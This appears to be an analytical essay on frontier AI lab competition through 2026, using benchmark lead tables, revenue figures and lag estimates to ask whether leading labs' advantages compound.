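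The company between a lab and its users sometimes gets the most useful data. A coding tool that offers several labs' models can record which edits developers keep and which they undo, while the lab may see only the requests. One such tool, Cursor, has been sold to a competitor of OpenAI. Commenting on a decision by OpenAI about Cursor's access to its models, IDC (2026) points out that the outputs of OpenAI's models could provide valuable training data for Grok. Greater use of its models through Cursor brings OpenAI revenue but may also help a rival.

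### ChatGPT as a test

OpenAI's growth in users has not given it a clear lead in model quality, which suggests that usage data does not reliably produce the best models. The company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 and only two points above Kimi K3, from Moonshot, a Chinese lab whose models are much less widely used.

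This doesn't prove that the data is useless, because OpenAI might have been further behind without it. Most people's chats also contain little that would help a model with the hard tasks in such an index. When someone asks for a recipe and then closes the app, OpenAI can't tell whether the recipe worked. A developer who deletes an agent's code gives a much clearer signal. A lab with fewer users could easily learn more about building agents if those users did work like coding.

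ChatGPT's users may also have improved it in ways the index doesn't measure, such as its tone or its answers to everyday questions. Some may stay because it remembers their earlier conversations. That would protect OpenAI's revenue without improving the model for anyone else, and could explain how OpenAI keeps so many users while other labs match or beat its models.

### Separating data from revenue

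A lab could measure the value of usage data by training several copies of a model with the same compute. One would train on all the available customer sessions, another on a tenth of them, and a third only on artificial sessions. The gap between the first two copies, especially on long tasks, would show how much a rival loses by having a tenth of the users. Cursor's live comparison comes closest to this experiment, but it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved with other data.

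Outsiders would have to look for cases in which data and revenue change separately. A lab gets more data but little extra revenue when it changes its consumer terms to allow more training, whereas a large business contract that bars training brings in only revenue. It would be good evidence for learning across users if a lab's models improved soon after such a change in terms, mainly on tasks the new data covers, and by more than expected from the lab's spending on compute and staff.

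Even if customers' data clearly improves the leader's models, the gap between labs might not widen. If a model learns from customers' corrections to avoid a common error, a rival can train on the improved outputs without seeing the corrections. The leader's advantage would last longest where the data improves something rivals can't easily observe, such as how an agent handles a rare failure several hours into a task.

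## Who has held the lead since 2022

The leading lab has so far not become harder to catch, though it should have if the loops through research agents, money, chips, staff and customers were strong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had the best public model at some point since 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic are now about level. But no other lab has ever led, and until June 2026 OpenAI regained first place every time it lost it.

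### The best public model

The table shows which lab had the highest-scoring public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at each point. ChatGPT made OpenAI the best-known lab in November 2022, but the table starts with GPT-4 because the index doesn't score models from before 2023. The scores up to Claude Fable 5 are the ones Epoch AI was using in September 2026.

| Lead began | Lab | Model | Index score | Lead lasted |
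|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 days |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 days |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 127.6, rising to 128.8 | 72 days |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 days |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 136.6, rising to 142.7 | 200 days |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 days |
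| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | 147.1, rising to 150.3 | 216 days |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 155.1, rising to 161.7 | 180 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | At least 65 days |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI, perhaps then Google | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon | 169 to 170 | Unclear |
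| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 8 days |
| 17 November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 each | Ongoing |

The sources differ on which model led in the autumn before Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's November newsletter gives GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 as the record that Fable 5.2 broke. But thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8, behind Fable 5.2 at 173.4. Google may well have led briefly, because PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 also overtook Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index that week.

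Between March 2023 and June 2026, OpenAI had the top model on about 86 percent of days. Excluding GPT-4's long lead, the figure is still 80 percent. Epoch AI found that the models that followed GPT-4 led for a median of about seven weeks. This makes the labs' positions look less stable than they were, because OpenAI was replacing its own model in eight of the 17 changes of top model in the September data.

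Eight of the nine changes of leader between labs were also narrow, with the new leader ahead by less than 3 points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points. The exception was o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points.

Even the June 2026 change in the lead depends on which version of Epoch AI's index is used. In the data Epoch AI used for its study of how long leads last, GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0. Fable 5 moved ahead when Epoch AI recalculated the index with newer data.

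The time rivals took to match each of OpenAI's leading models is a better test of whether leads compound. Rivals took 352 days to match GPT-4. They matched later leading models in between 38 days (GPT-4o) and 216 days (o3), with no sign of a steady increase. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it was almost 6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, the best public model from any other lab. At the usual pace of progress, that is a lead of about five months. Anthropic caught up in less than seven weeks, though it had a stronger model in private use by then.

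Two models with the same score on the index may not be equally useful. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

Many users prefer Anthropic's models anyway. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi found that most feedback on Astra was negative, although several people praised it for hard mathematics. At Every, a company that tests new models before release, nobody on the 30-person team who tested Astra went back to using it.

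### Revenue and customers

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly triple Anthropic's. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to Pejic. Anthropic had probably passed OpenAI by the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion. Pejic puts both companies' growth at roughly 50 percent a quarter, which implies that OpenAI took in a little under $7 billion in the second quarter.

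On those figures, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters, while the difference grew from about $5 billion to $7 billion. The dollar difference between any two companies of different sizes grows when both grow at the same rate, so this increase isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

The lead may already be shrinking. In late November, Parekh wrote that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion and that OpenAI's was headed to about $70 billion, which would leave Anthropic only 16 percent ahead. But OpenAI apparently hadn't reached that figure yet.

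Anthropic seems to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue while OpenAI still had the top public model on the index, which casts some doubt on the idea that the best model brings in the most customers. Companies may have been paying for something the index measures badly, such as how well a coding agent works with a team's existing software. Or customers may not care much about a lead of a few points.

Pejic also reports that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language model APIs, which let a company's own software use a model. That is close to double OpenAI's share. However, the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It also understates how much businesses use Google's AI, because many get it as part of Google's office software or cloud services and don't pay for it separately.

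There is little independent evidence to check Menlo's figure against. Sneos (2026), a blog, reported in May that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business adoption for the first time. That fits the revenue figures, but adoption usually means the number of companies that use a product, which is weak evidence of how much they spend.

OpenAI is still well ahead among consumers, with 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Pejic thinks this lead is shrinking dramatically because Google can promote its models through its search engine and on smartphones, but gives no figures. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue despite OpenAI's popularity with consumers.

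### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

If leads compound, trailing labs with less compute should fall further behind each year. The next table tests this by comparing the best Chinese model at various dates with the best model from any lab, using the same September data. The lag is the time since any lab first released a model with at least the same score.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
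|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 | 3 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 10 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 3 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7 | 4 |
| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 9 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 5 | 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4 | 5 |

The lag hasn't clearly grown in months or in points. Both measures grew a lot between January 2025 and March 2026, but DeepSeek-R1 had made the gap unusually small at the start of that period, and by July 2026 both had fallen by about half from their March levels. Measured from May 2024, the lag in months shrank by more than two-thirds.

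The first two rows show how much the choice of measure can matter. DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months late but only 3 points behind, because the best score had hardly moved since GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, released seven months after V2, was only 3 months late but 10 points behind, because OpenAI's reasoning models had just raised the best score sharply.

Open-weight models overlap heavily with Chinese ones, but some Chinese labs keep their best models closed. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, was available only through Alibaba's API. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models has stayed at three to four months since October 2025. Individual releases can lag much further. When Zhipu AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was 10 points below Fable 5 and came almost seven months after the first model at its level.

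In April, Epoch AI tentatively attributed the steady gap between Chinese and American models to a steady gap in compute. That would fit the view that scale alone matters. But copying could also produce a steady gap if followers need several months to train a new model once they know how.

Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese AI could widen in the near term, because American labs were building huge data centres while export controls limited China's supply of chips. It was less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, had also said the gap might be widening. The scores through July show no clear widening, but most of those data centres were still under construction.

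### Whether the 2023 forecast came true

Anthropic told investors in 2023 that nobody would be able to catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026. If "best" means first place on the index, the forecast has already failed for the 2025 models. Only OpenAI and Google led the index in 2025, but Anthropic, which ended that year with Claude Opus 4.5 5 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, took the lead in June 2026.

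A more generous reading of the forecast is that outsiders would become unable to catch a small group of labs. This has held up better, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only labs to lead before the end of 2025 and no other lab has led since. But the forecast was about the rounds of models after those of 2025 and 2026, so it can't be properly tested until 2027.

Three other labs have come close. The next table shows how far each was from the top score when it released a new best model of its own.

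| Lab | Closest approach | Widest gap since then | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 point (Llama 3.1, July 2024) | 12 points (Llama 4, April 2025) | 7 points |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 1 point (Grok 4, July 2025) | 9 points (Grok 4.5, July 2026) | 6 points |
| DeepSeek | 3 points (R1, January 2025) | 12 points (V4-Pro, April 2026) | 7 points |

All three labs fell back and then partly recovered. By August, each was about six months behind the leader. Some decline would be expected, because the table shows each lab at its best moment. Chance is a less likely explanation for why none of them passed the leader, despite coming so close.

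Meta seemed to be catching up in October with Muse Wonder Full, but a month later Fable 5.2 scored nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Pejic adds that Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok have little influence in the market, so neither lab has turned a fairly good model into a strong business.

New labs have also come closer to the lead than the forecast might suggest. Thinking Machines Lab, which first raised money in 2025, released a model in July 2026 that scored 150. That matched GPT-5, released eleven months earlier, but was 12 points below Fable 5.

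### A stable group without a stable leader

The same three labs can stay in front even if none of them stays ahead of the other two. If entry is very expensive, as people who attribute concentration to scale argue, one would expect the leading group to stay the same. One lab holding first place would be better evidence that leads compound. OpenAI has come closest to this since 2024, but it has repeatedly lost first place and regained it.

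OpenAI's repeated recoveries suggest that it had some lasting advantage over the others. This advantage looks more like the constant c in the gap equation than a self-reinforcing lead. If each lead had made the next one bigger, rivals would have taken longer and longer to catch up. The constant advantage may have come from OpenAI's larger compute budget or its early start on reasoning models.

The front group is less stable than it looks from the list of past leaders. In mid-August 2026, two labs led and several others were close together behind them. Google's best public model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within 2 points of Google. Google then reached about 170 with Gemini 4 Carbon, so a lab can drop out of the front group and get back in, at least if it has Google's resources.

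Observers still disagree about which labs are in the front group. Parekh and Pejic, writing eight days apart, both called the contest a two-horse race, but Parekh named Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic named Anthropic and Google. Parekh compared models, revenue and valuations, and Pejic gave more weight to who can keep raising money.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

The record covers only public models, and labs often have better ones that they haven't released publicly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's scores don't include Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have been ahead for some of the 180 days when the table shows OpenAI in the lead. That would make Anthropic's seven-week recovery less impressive, because it would mostly have been waiting to release something it already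 had.

OpenAI has an unreleased model too. Parekh estimates from OpenAI's chart that its pretraining loss is about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Loss has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, so the unreleased model is roughly two months ahead of the public one. That is more than enough to break a tie, but Anthropic probably has a similar unreleased model.

Governments now also affect release dates. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launching it and restored it later. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, attributes the suspension to the US government's worries about cyber risks, and reports that the White House then told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for similar reasons. For a while, then, the public could not use either lab's best model.

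Slow compounding is also hard to detect in four years. A three-month lead that grew by 20 percent a year would be only about 18 days longer after a year. At the usual pace of progress, 18 days is worth less than 1 point on the index, and the uncertainty in a single score is several times larger than that. The frequent changes of leader are good evidence against fast compounding, but they can't rule out slow compounding hidden by other forces.

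The most serious reason for doubt is that strong research agents are so new. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, so only about the last year of the record offers much evidence of their effect. The lead changed hands at least five times in that year, compared with six times in the previous two and a half years. If agents were already locking in a leader, the lead should have changed hands less often.

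Until recently, rivals could use one another's best public models for research. This started to change with Anthropic's Fable 5, which has safeguards against outsiders using it to develop frontier AI, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic's own researchers can use both Fable and the more powerful Mythos for this work. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards from users to make them harder to get around, then disclosed them after an outcry. It says it wants to keep foreign adversaries from eroding America's advantage. If other leading labs add similar safeguards, followers will have to rely on their own agents for this work.

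Agents could also help two or three labs pull away from everyone else without giving any one of them a secure lead. The autumn's scores are consistent with this. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a top score of about 168 for early November, with a 90 percent range up to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. The best score rose by more than 11 points in the five months after Fable 5, about twice the usual pace. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would have had to gain about as much since August just to stay six or seven points behind.
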